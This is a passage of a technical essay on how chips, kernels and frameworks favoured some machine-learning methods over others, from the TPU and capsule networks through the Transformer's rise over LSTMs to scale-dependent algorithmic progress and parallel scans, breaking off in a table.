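| Type of network | Share of TPUs, July 2016 | Steps per byte of weights | Trillion operations per second | Speed compared with a CPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain layers | 61% | 200 and 168 | 12.3 and 9.7 | 41.0 and 18.5 times |
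| LSTM | 29% | 64 and 96 | 3.7 and 2.8 | 3.5 and 1.2 times |
| Convolutional | 5% | 2,888 and 1,750 | 86.0 and 14.1 | 40.3 and 71.0 times |

The TPU suited convolutional networks much better than LSTMs, although LSTMs accounted for almost six times as much of Google's work. An LSTM's weights did not fit on the chip, so the TPU had to fetch them again for every step of a sequence, and it used each fetched weight only for the examples in the current batch. Batches were small because users were waiting for answers.

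Some of this handicap came from the short schedule. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the faster memory of a GPU of the time would have tripled its speed in practice. To save time, the designers also left out support for sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero.

Outside Google, chip researchers concentrated even more on convolutional networks, the method that was winning image contests. At a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural-network accelerators dealt with convolutional networks, and only two mentioned any other kind.

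Early GPUs used the same circuits for matrix products and everything else. In 2017, NVIDIA added its own matrix circuits, the Tensor Cores, to the V100 GPU. They gave the chip a peak of 125 teraflops for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, while its ordinary circuits reached about 31 teraflops at the same precision. A FLOP outside a matrix product therefore took four times as long as one inside it, even before delays from memory.

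### Capsule networks

In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google proposed capsule networks as an alternative to convolutional networks, which handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together poorly. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a small group of numbers that can describe the position and angle of a part such as a nose. Capsules for parts then predict what the capsule for the whole face should output, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree.

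*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes an attempt to run capsule networks fast. These networks use an operation called a convolutional capsule, which lacked a good kernel. It slides across an image like an ordinary convolution, but multiplies small matrices instead of single numbers. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and TPUs, which almost all machine-learning research used.

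One solution was to let a compiler search for a fast kernel. In about 17 minutes, a tool called Tensor Comprehensions found one that ran faster than a hand-tuned program, but a whole network may need many kernels. The search was also unreliable. For an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching produced code 8 times slower than it should have been.

In practice, the easiest and fastest solution was to build the operation from pieces that TensorFlow and PyTorch already had. Barham and Isard found that this meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary. The roofline rule shows why that is slow. A program that fetches two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers from memory, multiplies them and writes back the result does about 1.3 FLOPs per byte moved. The V100 could move 0.9 terabytes per second, so it needed about 139 FLOPs per byte to reach full speed. Such a program would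 therefore use about 1 per cent of the chip's capacity for matrix arithmetic. A dedicated kernel could keep the small matrices on the chip and avoid most of the memory traffic.

Barham and Isard thought the trouble extended to programming languages. In existing frameworks, programmers refer to the dimensions of a table of numbers by position, so they have to remember that, say, the third one is height. Names would be clearer and make code easier to reuse. But names are hard to add because existing kernels require dimensions in a fixed order, and kernel writers have little reason to support a feature that no framework offers. Framework developers and kernel writers are each waiting for the other, like Bresnahan's two inventors.

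These measurements concern only speed, and they do not show that capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones if both had had good kernels. In *CapsAcc*, Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique proposed the first specialised hardware for capsule networks and wrote, prematurely, that these networks had already overtaken convolutional ones. Like Bell Labs' ANNA, their design could run trained networks but not train them.

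### Saving arithmetic without saving time

Other methods lost much of their advantage because they saved operations that took the new chips almost no time. One was pruning, which removes the least important weights from a trained network. Unstructured pruning can remove weights anywhere in the matrix, and it can often remove most of them with little loss of accuracy.

Removing 90 per cent of the weights removes 90 per cent of the multiplications. But a chip that multiplies whole blocks can only skip a block if every weight in it is zero. If the zeros are scattered at random, a 4 × 4 block has a 0.9¹⁶, or 19 per cent, chance of being empty, and one the size of the TPU's grid has practically none. A program can instead use the chip's ordinary circuits and multiply only the remaining weights. Let r be the share of weights that remain and e the share of peak speed that the ordinary circuits reach.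 On a V100, pruning saves time only if

r ÷ (31 × e) < 1 ÷ 125, or r < 0.25 × e.

Even if ordinary circuits are perfectly efficient, pruning has to remove three-quarters of the weights to match the speed of the dense matrix on Tensor Cores. If scattered memory accesses reduce the circuits' efficiency, e, to a quarter, it has to remove 94 per cent. This calculation favours the dense matrix by assuming that the Tensor Cores run at their peak. It also applies only when arithmetic is the bottleneck; when memory is, storing fewer weights can still save time.

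Depthwise convolutions reduce arithmetic in a more regular way. Inside a convolutional network, an image has many channels, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at every position. An ordinary filter combines all the channels, whereas a depthwise filter processes only one, and a second layer then mixes the channels at each position. With 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, the ordinary layer needs 3 × 3 × 256 × 256, or about 590,000, multiplications per position. The depthwise layer needs 2,304 and the mixing layer 65,536, for a total of about 68,000, which is 8.7 times fewer.

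The saving in time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because each layer also has to read 256 numbers per position and write 256, a total of 1,024 bytes with 16-bit numbers. On a V100 this takes 1.1 nanoseconds. The ordinary layer needs 9.4 nanoseconds for its arithmetic, so memory does not slow it down. The two new layers each spend longer on memory traffic than on arithmetic, and together need about 2.3 nanoseconds. This makes them 4.1 times faster than the ordinary layer, although they reduce the arithmetic by a factor of 8.7. The depthwise layer takes half of their time but does only 3 per cent of their arithmetic.

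These are the best possible times, and real kernels were slower. *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lavin, 2024) defines efficiency as the time a network's multiplications would take at the GPU's peak speed, divided by the time the network actually takes. EfficientNet, a family of networks built on depthwise convolutions, reached only 5 to 8 per cent. Lavin's own network, with kernels that run a block of several layers together, reached 47 to 55 per cent on the same GPU. Lavin changed both the network and the kernels, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but it shows that the low efficiency of networks like EfficientNet was not a fixed property of the GPU.

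### Hooker's hardware lottery

Hooker set out the idea of the hardware lottery in 2020, with capsule networks as her main recent example. Her argument begins with the separation between chip designers and machine-learning researchers. For decades general-purpose processors improved so predictably that neither group had much reason to consult the other. A new chip usually cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to produce, and chip companies kept their plans secret. Researchers could not influence any of this, so they treated the hardware as given and rarely asked whether it had caused an idea to fail.

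Hooker then cites the first sentence of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, a method fails if anything it depends on is missing. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Suppose half of all new methods are good, and a good one succeeds only if the available chips, software and data all suit it, with an independent 70 per cent chance for each. A good method then succeeds 34 per cent of the time. If bad methods always fail, one failure lowers the chance that a method is good only from 50 to 40 per cent.

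These chances are correlated. Programmers write the best software for the most popular chips, and chip designers look at what popular software does, so a method that suits the chips will often suit the software too. This helps methods close to the mainstream and makes an unusual one less likely to have all the hardware and software it needs.

Finally, Hooker argued that leaving the mainstream becomes more expensive as chips specialise. A new chip design pays off only if people will use it for more than three years, so companies optimise for established models with known customers. She expected chip makers to fix some of the resulting problems, including the poor support for pruning, because researchers already agreed that pruning was useful. She worried more about ideas too new for any such agreement. She saw some reason to think that very different methods might work, since the human brain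 learns from fewer examples and uses about as much power as an electric shaver.

### The software lottery

Software can favour methods in the same way. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language-processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and several described this effect, which the paper calls a "software lottery". One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Another, from industry, recalled spending about 90 per cent of the time reprogramming other people's methods. Once most authors published code in a few shared frameworks, new students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months.

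Researchers also came to rely on the same trained models. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. Not all of them used it, but only two other papers had ever been cited by at least 20 per cent of the archive's papers in a single year. Gururaja and colleagues compare popular software to a hidden research grant, which lets a group attempt larger projects as long as they fit the tools. Groups that want to do something else don't get this help, but still have to compete on the same benchmarks.

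The interviewees also saw benefits, especially that results had become easier to reproduce. They had all published at least three papers in the field, so the study leaves out people who gave up early, perhaps because their ideas did not fit the tools. The study is good evidence of how researchers choose methods, but it cannot show whether the neglected methods would have worked.

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and two others (2023) measured how badly code runs on a chip it was not written for, which is another drawback of depending on particular tools. They took more than 60 functions each from PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a newer Google framework, choosing the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest. They then ran the frameworks' own tests of these functions on an NVIDIA GPU and a Google TPU.

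| Framework | Functions failing at least one test on the GPU | Functions failing at least one test on the TPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were no more likely to work on the TPU, where 46 per cent of the 20 that PyTorch users called most often failed. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both the GPU and the TPU, 35 ran more than 10 times slower on the TPU. Sorting a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. An ordinary convolution took only 1.5 times as long, so a researcher with a standard network might hardly have noticed the problem.

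Users would probably experience smaller slowdowns than the tests showed, because the tests were short. A training run repeats the same operations for days, which can spread out the time spent preparing them for the chip. About a fifth of the TPU failures in PyTorch and TensorFlow occurred because the chip's number format was less precise than the test required, and many neural networks tolerate lower precision.

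Mince and colleagues tested all three frameworks on the same two chips. On the TPU, 97 per cent of the JAX functions passed, and most ran faster than on the GPU. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, whereas PyTorch gained TPU support later, through a separate library. So most of PyTorch's failures came from missing software, which costs much less to develop than a new chip.

### Influence in both directions

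Hooker's critics can point to the order of events. Neural networks had already succeeded in speech and image recognition, using gaming cards, when Google decided to build the TPU in 2013. cuDNN appeared in 2014 and Tensor Cores in 2017. All three were responses to that success, and Google's was also a response to a specific forecast of demand. This leaves less room for luck than the word "lottery" suggests, at least after 2012. It is compatible with Hooker's claim about rising costs, because a chip that companies build for good commercial reasons still widens the gap between the methods it suits and all the others.

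It is harder to find out how much progress the hardware lottery has prevented, because that would require knowing how a neglected method would have performed with chips, kernels and years of tuning as good as its rival's. Nobody pays for that comparison, and Hooker concedes that this alternative history is hard to model. In 2020 she also doubted that ever larger neural networks would keep producing gains. Later results have counted against that view, since the strongest AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that rely heavily on matrix multiplication. But those networks also received most of the money and engineering, so their success shows that investing in them was worthwhile without showing that every alternative was worse.

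In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, both to have methods ready when the chips arrive and to show chip makers that there is a market. Their history of machine translation gives some support to the first reason. In 2006 a team built a translation system that used a small neural network to judge which sentences sounded natural. The idea attracted little interest until 2014, when GPUs had become much more powerful. Within about two years neural systems were winning the annual translation contests, and in 2016 Google Translate switched to them. The early work did not lead to the development of those GPUs, however, so this example does not support the second reason.

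By 2020, researchers had shown that neural networks could still work after pruning, which sets many of their weights to zero. This led NVIDIA to add circuits that skip zeros to its A100 GPU. The circuits work only if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so researchers who wanted the extra speed had to change their pruning methods to produce that pattern.

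## The Transformer and training in parallel, 2017 to 2023

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a language network without the part that has to run one word at a time. This was a much bigger change than arranging zeros to suit the A100, which altered one detail of a method. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, built the network and presented it as a translation system. Google's own translation service then used LSTMs, which process words one at a time.

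### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers through a sentence, a memory and an output. At each word, it combines the word's own numbers with the previous output to compute four sets of weighted sums. Three of these become gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of something passes through. The fourth is proposed new content. The LSTM then computes

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

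new output = output gate × tanh(new memory),

where tanh is a curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. If one number in the memory is 0.8, its forget gate 0.9, its input gate 0.5 and the new content −0.4, the new memory is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. With a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0, the memory stays as it was, so the network can remember a plural subject until the verb arrives.

If each list holds d numbers, a step takes 8d² multiplications. Half of them involve only the current word, so a GPU can do them for the whole sentence in advance. The other half depend on the previous output, so they can't start until the network has finished the previous word. With d = 512, that is about a million multiplications per word.

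A GPU can partly make up for an LSTM's step-by-step processing by handling many sentences at once, but Vaswani and colleagues objected that long sequences take up so much memory that few fit in a batch. Their batches held about 25,000 tokens of the source language, which is 500 sentences of 50 tokens, or about 62 on each of their eight GPUs. With texts of 3,000 tokens, the same batch would hold about eight, one per GPU. An LSTM processing one text per GPU would have to do 3,000 matrix-vector products in a row, which would leave most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle.

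### Attention

Attention lets each word take information directly from any other word. Since 2014, researchers had mostly added it to recurrent networks, but the Transformer used it without recurrence.

In the blog post *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), one of the model's designers, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network reading from left to right has to keep information about "bank" through each word that follows until "river" shows which kind of bank is meant. An attention layer compares the two words in a single step.

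To do this, the layer multiplies each word's vector by three different matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the query of "bank" by the key of each word in the sentence, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the query and key match well. Softmax turns the sums into proportions, and the new vector for "bank" is the average of all the values, weighted by those proportions. If the sum is 2 for "river" and 0 for each of two other words, "river" gets e² ÷ (e² + 2), or 79 per cent of the weight, and the others get about 11 per cent each.

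With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d_k) V,

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped and d_k is the length of a query. It consists of two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them, and no word has to wait for another.

The square root in the attention formula results from a choice that suited the hardware. An older kind of attention compares each query and key with a small neural network. In theory it takes a similar amount of work, and it does better than unscaled dot products when the vectors are long. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products anyway because highly optimised matrix-multiplication code made them much faster and saved memory. They suspected that the dot products of long vectors become so large that softmax hardly responds to small changes, which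 stalls learning, so they divided by the square root of the vector length. If the numbers in two vectors of length 64 are random with a variance of 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by √64 brings it back to 1. The published design kept dot products, although the team's tests hinted that a more sophisticated comparison might improve translations.

Giving up recurrence also created problems. A weighted average does not depend on word order, so the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. Averaging also blurs details, so they split the attention in each layer into eight smaller calculations, called heads, with separate weights. After the attention, each layer applies an ordinary two-layer network to every position.

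During training the correct translation is already known, so the Transformer can predict all of its words at once. A mask stops each position from using the words that come after it. When the trained network translates a new sentence, it still writes one token at a time, as an LSTM does. The parallelism therefore speeds up training much more than translation, and "Attention Is All You Need" lists making generation less sequential as a goal for later research.

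### Steps, operations and distance

Vaswani and colleagues compared attention with other layers by the number of steps that must run one after another, the number of operations per layer, and the number of steps a signal takes between the two most distant words. The last number matters for learning because the error signal has to travel back along the same path. The table applies their formulas to a sentence of n = 50 tokens, vectors of d = 512 numbers and convolutional filters k = 3 tokens wide. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the results are rough.

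| Layer | Steps in sequence | Operations | Longest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 1 | n²d = 1.3 million | 1 |
| Recurrent | n = 50 | nd² = 13 million | n = 50 |
| Convolutional | 1 | knd² = 39 million | log_k(n), about 4 |

Attention takes fewer operations than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, which was usual for single sentences. With 512 numbers per vector, the two take equally many operations at 512 tokens, and attention takes eight times as many at 4,096. Convolution has a short path only if the inputs to its filters lie further apart with each layer. With ordinary filters, the signal would need about 17 layers.

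The operation counts understate the Transformer's arithmetic because they cover only the comparison between words. Each token needs another 12d² multiplications to compute the queries, keys and values, mix the heads and run the two-layer network. For the 50-token sentence, a complete Transformer layer needs about 160 million multiplications and a complete LSTM layer of the same width needs about 105 million, so the Transformer layer does roughly 50% more arithmetic. It can still finish sooner because it does the work in a few large matrix multiplications, while the LSTM layer spreads half of its work over 50 consecutive steps.

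### Twelve hours on eight GPUs

The team trained its networks on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million weights, took 12 hours to train, and the big model, with 213 million, took 3.5 days. The table compares them with earlier systems on two standard translation tests. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and higher scores are better. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks.

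| System | English–German, BLEU | English–French, BLEU | Training cost, German, FLOPs | Training cost, French, FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
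| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

(One passage of the paper gives 41.0 for the big model's French score, but its abstract and results table give 41.8.)

The base Transformer's result in German is the most impressive. It beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, with about a third of the training compute of the earlier system that used the least. In French, the base model did worse than the older systems, but the big model beat them with less than a quarter of their training compute. Training the big model for German took as much compute as training Google's LSTM.

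Vaswani and colleagues calculated these FLOP figures by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's speed, so the figures include unused capacity as well as the arithmetic performed. By the 6ND rule, each training step of the base model took about 10¹³ FLOPs, with about 25,000 source tokens going through one half of the model and 25,000 target tokens through the other. At the assumed speed, the eight GPUs could have done 3 × 10¹³ in the 0.4 seconds that a step took, so the Transformer used about a third of their capacity. Without the same figure for the LSTM system, we can't tell from the table how much of the reduction came from doing less arithmetic and how much from keeping the chips busier. Uszkoreit wrote that the Transformer needed less computation and also suited current chips much better, and that together these made training as much as ten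 times as fast.

The convolutional network helps test the second claim. Its designers had also wanted to reduce sequential computation, and it too processes all positions at once. Yet in translation into German it scored two points less than the base Transformer, with three times the training computation. If suiting the GPU had been enough, the two should have scored about the same. Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The Transformer team trained a small version to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences from only 40,000 examples, a task where computing time was hardly the obstacle. It scored 91.3, while an earlier recurrent network trained on the same sentences scored 88.3. The best specialised system, also built on a recurrent network, scored 93.3.

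The Transformer didn't need the newest chips either. By the paper's method of estimating computation, the base model would have taken about 12 days to train on the two gaming cards used for AlexNet in 2012, which had a peak of about 1.6 teraflops each. The batches would have had to be smaller to fit in memory. Researchers in 2012 did not yet have attention for translation, which dates from 2014, or several techniques that the Transformer used to make deep networks trainable. These included the Adam method of adjusting weights (2015), shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network (both 2016).

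Faster chips made the design easier to find. "Attention Is All You Need" reports 18 variations on the base model, with different numbers of heads, layers and other settings. If each took about as long to train as the base model, all 18 took nine days of computing on the P100 machine and would have taken seven months on the AlexNet cards. The team also released its software, and Uszkoreit told readers they could train their own Transformer with a few commands.

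### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a well-known essay by Richard Sutton, explains such successes without saying much about chips. Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use a lot of it eventually outperform this approach by a large margin. He names two such methods, search and learning.

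Sutton's examples come from games, speech recognition and computer vision. A computer using deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced methods that searched for edges and simple shapes.

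The essay doesn't discuss the Transformer, but it suggests an explanation for its success. Only some methods keep improving as they get more computation. In this explanation, hardware largely determines when one of them succeeds but has little influence on which one does.

Sutton's argument is harder to distinguish from the hardware lottery than it looks. He mainly contrasts learning with built-in human knowledge, but LSTMs and Transformers both learn from examples, and an LSTM has no more grammar built in than a Transformer does. To explain why the Transformer won, the argument needs the further claim that some learning methods make better use of extra computation. Sutton treats computation as a single quantity that gets cheaper, but after 2003, when individual processors stopped improving quickly, the kind that got cheaper was parallel. In 2017, a method that could use growing computation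 was therefore more or less the same as one that suited a GPU.

The Transformer may have replaced LSTMs because it fitted the chips of the time, or because it gets better results from the same amount of arithmetic. If chips had instead become a thousand times faster at doing one step after another, LSTMs might still be the standard under the first explanation, while under the second the Transformer should have won anyway. Researchers can test the second explanation by training both networks with the same number of FLOPs and ignoring how long each one takes.

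Sutton's evidence is inconclusive because he describes only methods that succeeded. People find out that a method scales once somebody has scaled it, and Sutton gives no way to recognise such a method earlier. His chess example also involved special hardware, as he mentions. The modern vision networks he cites contain some human knowledge, since convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. The Transformer works without that assumption, but Sutton doesn't say how much built-in knowledge is too much.

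### The LSTM and the Transformer at equal compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later ran a comparison of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They were trying to find out which inventions were responsible for the efficiency gains estimated in an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper analysed more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient.

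They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. They counted compute in FLOPs, so the measure leaves out any gain from running faster on a GPU.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed recent inventions one at a time from a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights. Most made little difference. Normalising the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain, the Adam method of adjusting weights gave 1.67, a newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, gives 21.7. But when they compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9.

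They explain the difference by comparing it to a modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T. The old engine would probably run worse there than in its original car. The parts of a modern Transformer similarly make each other more effective, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

The researchers used published estimates for three inventions they did not test. These gave a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied by the factors for the inventions they did test, these came to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

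All of these tests used very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained a series of larger and larger networks on text from the web: modern Transformers, Transformers with most of the inventions since 2017 removed, and LSTMs. They measured the loss, which is lower when a network gives the correct next token a higher probability. Some uncertainty always remains because text is not fully predictable, and they put this floor at 1.9. With C for compute in FLOPs, the best results followed these curves:

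Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's curve falls more steeply, so its advantage grows with compute. The two exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain from switching to a Transformer. The gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, where a network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5 per cent. It was 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, where that probability is about 1.2 per cent, and would be about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. The older Transformers had an exponent of 0.089, so the post-2017 inventions that were tested hardly changed the slope.

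This suggests that the Transformer didn't win only because GPUs ran it faster. An LSTM that needed 77 times as many FLOPs would have lost even on a chip that ran both networks equally well. Any difference in speed would multiply that disadvantage. If a GPU ran the LSTM's operations at a third of the speed, the LSTM would take 231 times as long to train. The evidence fits Sutton's explanation better, but the gap became this wide at amounts of compute that were affordable only because of parallel chips.

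The other change whose value grew with compute was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between larger networks and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger networks. For ten times the compute, their formula gives about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that weights and text should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from the published formulas without testing it, and they had to assume that developers had followed the old rule.

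For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, their reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other inventions | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, better tokens, many small inventions or errors in their exponents.

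If they are right, much of the measured progress came from applying an old invention on a larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical world in which everybody switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and invents nothing more until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with compute, the usual statistics record a tenfold improvement in methods. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a mixture-of-experts Transformer. As developers use more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

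### How much the small runs can support

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, less than half as many as the 2017 base model, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The figures for 2023 assume that both curves continue for about another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents a quarter smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Another way of varying the gap gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in all these cases, so the ranking is much more reliable than the totals.

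Anson Ho, the 2024 estimate's lead author, has also criticised the long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepts that scale-dependent gains are part of the explanation but argues that better training data is also important. Writing in early 2026, he points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with different datasets, so their results can't rule out a role for better data.

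The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. It had a single layer, whereas Google's translation LSTM of 2016 had eight each in its encoder and decoder. Gundlach and colleagues did try two layers, which gave worse results at every size, but extra layers might help only in much larger networks. The training signal in their LSTM reached back 32 tokens, while the Transformer learned from sequences of 128. The experiments left out later improvements to LSTMs and the recurrent networks that researchers have since redesigned to train in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years learning to scale Transformers. Such knowledge complements a method just as hardware and tools do, and researchers build up more of it for the method that wins.

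Other research partly supports the direction of the result. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain from the Transformer at about 60, close to the 77 from the new experiments. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech. But several studies, including one by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, found that changing a network's design hardly affected the slope.

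Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much depends on scale. They count mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, with a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs in one paper and 20 at 10²⁰ in the other.

### Whether developers looked for methods that scale

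Suppose that most progress really did come from methods that need a lot of compute. This could be a fact about what methods exist, or it could reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the second possibility in an appendix. Economists usually assume that

capability = A × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Doubling A then helps equally at any scale. In the opposite extreme,

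capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T.

With A = 10 and T = 4, capability is 16, and doubling A to 20 leaves it at 16. If T then rises to 20 as well, capability becomes 400, because the better methods now have enough compute. Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's work shows "conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong, but experiments with 29 million weights can't support so strong a claim.

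Their alternative explanation is induced innovation, which they call "directed technical change". Developers who expect much more compute next year have more reason to look for methods that will use it than for methods that get the most out of a small, fixed amount of compute. Developers also couldn't test a method that needed far more compute than they had. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from the past about what researchers would find if compute stopped growing. They might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

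The correction of 2022 fits this explanation fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistaken rule survived for two years because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding the error took many expensive runs. Forethought describes a similar effect that doesn't require anyone to plan ahead. As training runs grow, a scale-dependent method's advantage grows too and becomes harder to overlook. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would obviously have beaten an LSTM.

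The Transformer is weaker evidence. Its designers clearly looked for a method that used parallel chips, which is induced innovation in the ordinary sense. But in their paper they justify the design by faster training and shorter paths between words, and do not measure whether its advantage over LSTMs grew with compute. They may have found the steeper curve by luck. The later inventions also fit the theory poorly. Developers adopted them while training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, yet those that Gundlach and colleagues tested raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. If expecting more compute reliably led researchers to methods that favour large scale, the exponent would probably have risen more.

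A better test would be to look for methods with the opposite bias, which help small training runs but lose their value in large ones. Forethought mentions data filtering as one candidate. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that filtering nothing is best when there is enough compute. A laboratory that expected to stay small would have good reason to work on filtering, while one that expected its budget to grow fourfold every year might soon give it up.

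## Older and rival methods redesigned to fit the chips, 2018 to 2026

The version of the LSTM that the Transformer replaced had to process text one word at a time because of one feature of its formula. Some researchers have since removed that feature, and others have found an algorithm that computes it in parallel. Meanwhile, engineers rewrote the Transformer's calculations to run faster on the same chips.

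### The parallel scan

Suppose a recurrent network updates its state, h, by the formula

h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t,

where a_t and b_t depend only on the current token. The second step seems to need the result of the first. But substituting the first step into the second gives

h_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × h_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2),

which again has the form "a number times the state, plus another number". A computer can therefore merge two steps into one before it knows the state they start from.

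A parallel scan merges steps so that several processors can work at the same time. In an example with four steps, each step multiplies the state by a = 0.5 and then adds b, which is 4, 2, 6 and 1 in turn. Starting from 0 and working one step at a time, the states are 4, 4, 8 and 5. In parallel, one processor merges the first two steps into a single step with a = 0.25 and b = 4, while another merges the last two, which happen to give the same values. In the second round, merging the two pairs gives b = 0.25 × 4 + 4 = 5, which is the final state because the starting state is 0. Another processor finds the third state in the same round, 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8. Each round doubles the number of steps that a merged step covers, so 8 steps take 3 rounds and 4,096 steps take 12.

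A parallel scan takes extra arithmetic. Martin and Cundy (2017) estimated in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* that a practical version does about three times as much work as going step by step, so it needs at least three processors to match the step-by-step speed. GPUs had hundreds or thousands, but coordinating them also takes time. The table shows their scan kernel's speed relative to a step-by-step kernel on the same GPU, for one sequence and a state of 32 numbers.

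| Sequence length | Speed compared with step by step |
| --- | --- |
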